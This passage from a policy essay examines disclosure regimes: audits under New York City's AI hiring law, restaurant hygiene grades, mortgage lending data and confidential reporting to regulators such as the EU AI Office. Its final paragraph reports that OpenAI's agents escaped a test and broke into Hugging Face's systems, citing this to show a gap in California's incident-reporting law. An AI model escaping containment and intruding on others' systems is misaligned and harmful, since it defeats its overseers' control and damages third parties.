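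Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could help the person suing. Several auditors in a related study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit that showed ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

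For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study had found only nine such ratios out of 386. The two results are compatible because an audit with many ratios needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53%.

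The law therefore brought some disparities to light, but the audits were poor evidence about any particular employer. The rules let employers pool data with other users of the same tool, so an audit on a company's website may contain little or none of that company's own data. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants, and in one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores treat all groups alike, so they can't show whether the real tool does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

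The most common defect, found in 83% of the audits, was that the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the true rate for women is 45 / 120 = 37.5% and the ratio falls to 0.75. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, women did slightly better than men. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because it puts all the applicants with missing data in one group. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share falls to 28%.

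The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, noticed little of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of which never reached the department. The department relied on complaints, but applicants are often unaware that a tool has screened them, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

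This record supports nearly all the critics, but many of the defects come from the law's design. Employers posted audits in different parts of their websites and sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard format and a duty to keep old versions. A law could also require employers who consider themselves exempt to say so and explain why, so that any false claim would at least be in writing.

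Enforcement may also improve. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained money, staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), and a new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the department can use them under Local Law 144, it could demand that employers that consider themselves exempt explain why.

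The law seems to have changed some behaviour even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires an audit of the people who read applications instead.

### Disclosures that worked, or seemed to

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies for *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found many failures. In the successful cases, people received the information when they were making a choice and changed that choice because of it, which gave the company a reason to improve.

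The best-known example for advocates of disclosure is the restaurant hygiene grade. Los Angeles County introduced letter grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Customers can easily understand an A, B or C, and can usually find another restaurant nearby.

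The case for restaurant grades has not held up well. For a 2012 article, *Fudging the Nudge*, the legal scholar Daniel Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a restaurant's score poorly predicted its next one, and disputes over grades took inspectors' time away from serious hazards. In 2019 Ho and two colleagues returned to the Los Angeles figures. The largest salmonella outbreak in Southern California's history had begun before the county introduced grades, so illness would have fallen anyway. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. Restaurants may have become cleaner, but the evidence no longer shows that grading reduced illness.

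*Full Disclosure* also covers mortgage lending, which is a closer match for the lender. Under a 1975 law, most American mortgage lenders report their loans to the government, which publishes the data. Since 1990 the data have included each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether the lender approved the loan. Journalists and community groups used the figures to show that lenders refused Black applicants more often than white ones. Lenders replied that the data left out credit histories. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston then collected these and dozens of other facts from local lenders, and reported in 1992 that they refused Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. Economists argued for years about errors in the Boston data, but the public figures had prompted a much better investigation.

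New York's hiring law lacked the following features of mortgage reporting. Mortgage lenders report in a standard form to a central body, and they cannot escape the duty by describing their decisions differently. Community groups could also use the figures when a bank wanted to merge, because federal regulators consider its record of serving its local area before they approve a merger.

### Giving records to a regulator in confidence

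The Boston investigation relied on details that lenders would not have published. Because of cases like this, some defenders of disclosure want companies to give sensitive records to a regulator that can keep them secret and impose penalties. A vendor that writes vaguely because rivals and copyright lawyers will read the document has less excuse when only an official will read it. The regulator can hire experts, which answers Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection about readers. Applicants do not have to investigate their own cases, which answers much of Edwards and Veale's objection.

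The EU's AI Office already has some of the necessary powers, but Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access is not enough while providers decide what counts as relevant. One of her examples is OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks in capability tests, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, as if the model could have done the task. This avoids underestimating the model's abilities but risks overestimating them. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but the report does not distinguish it from a purely technical step. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in development where such choices arise, and that providers explain what they chose at each one. These explanations would also provide some of the reasons that Orr finds missing.

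When companies disclose information only to a regulator, the public has to trust the regulator instead of the company. New York's department found one problem in 32 audits, and academic researchers could examine the audits only because employers had published them. Secrecy also distorts what outsiders study. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* gives the example of the Washington Post, which analysed C4, a public dataset, because it could not see the data behind ChatGPT. Developers that publish their data therefore get most of the criticism.

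Critics and supporters of transparency agree more than the titles of their works suggest. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, which argues for a minimum standard of disclosure, concedes that basic facts about data sources "will not be sufficient to support full accountability", but considers them necessary for other kinds of regulation. Shen and colleagues, despite their criticism, call demands for data transparency crucial. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are the exception because they would abandon most mandated disclosure to consumers. The others mainly disagree about who should receive the information, how detailed it should be, and whether to fight for disclosure before fighting for the power to act on it.

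A duty to report to a regulator also has to cover the right events. Goyal and colleagues note that when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, OpenAI had no legal duty to report it under California's SB 53. That law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.
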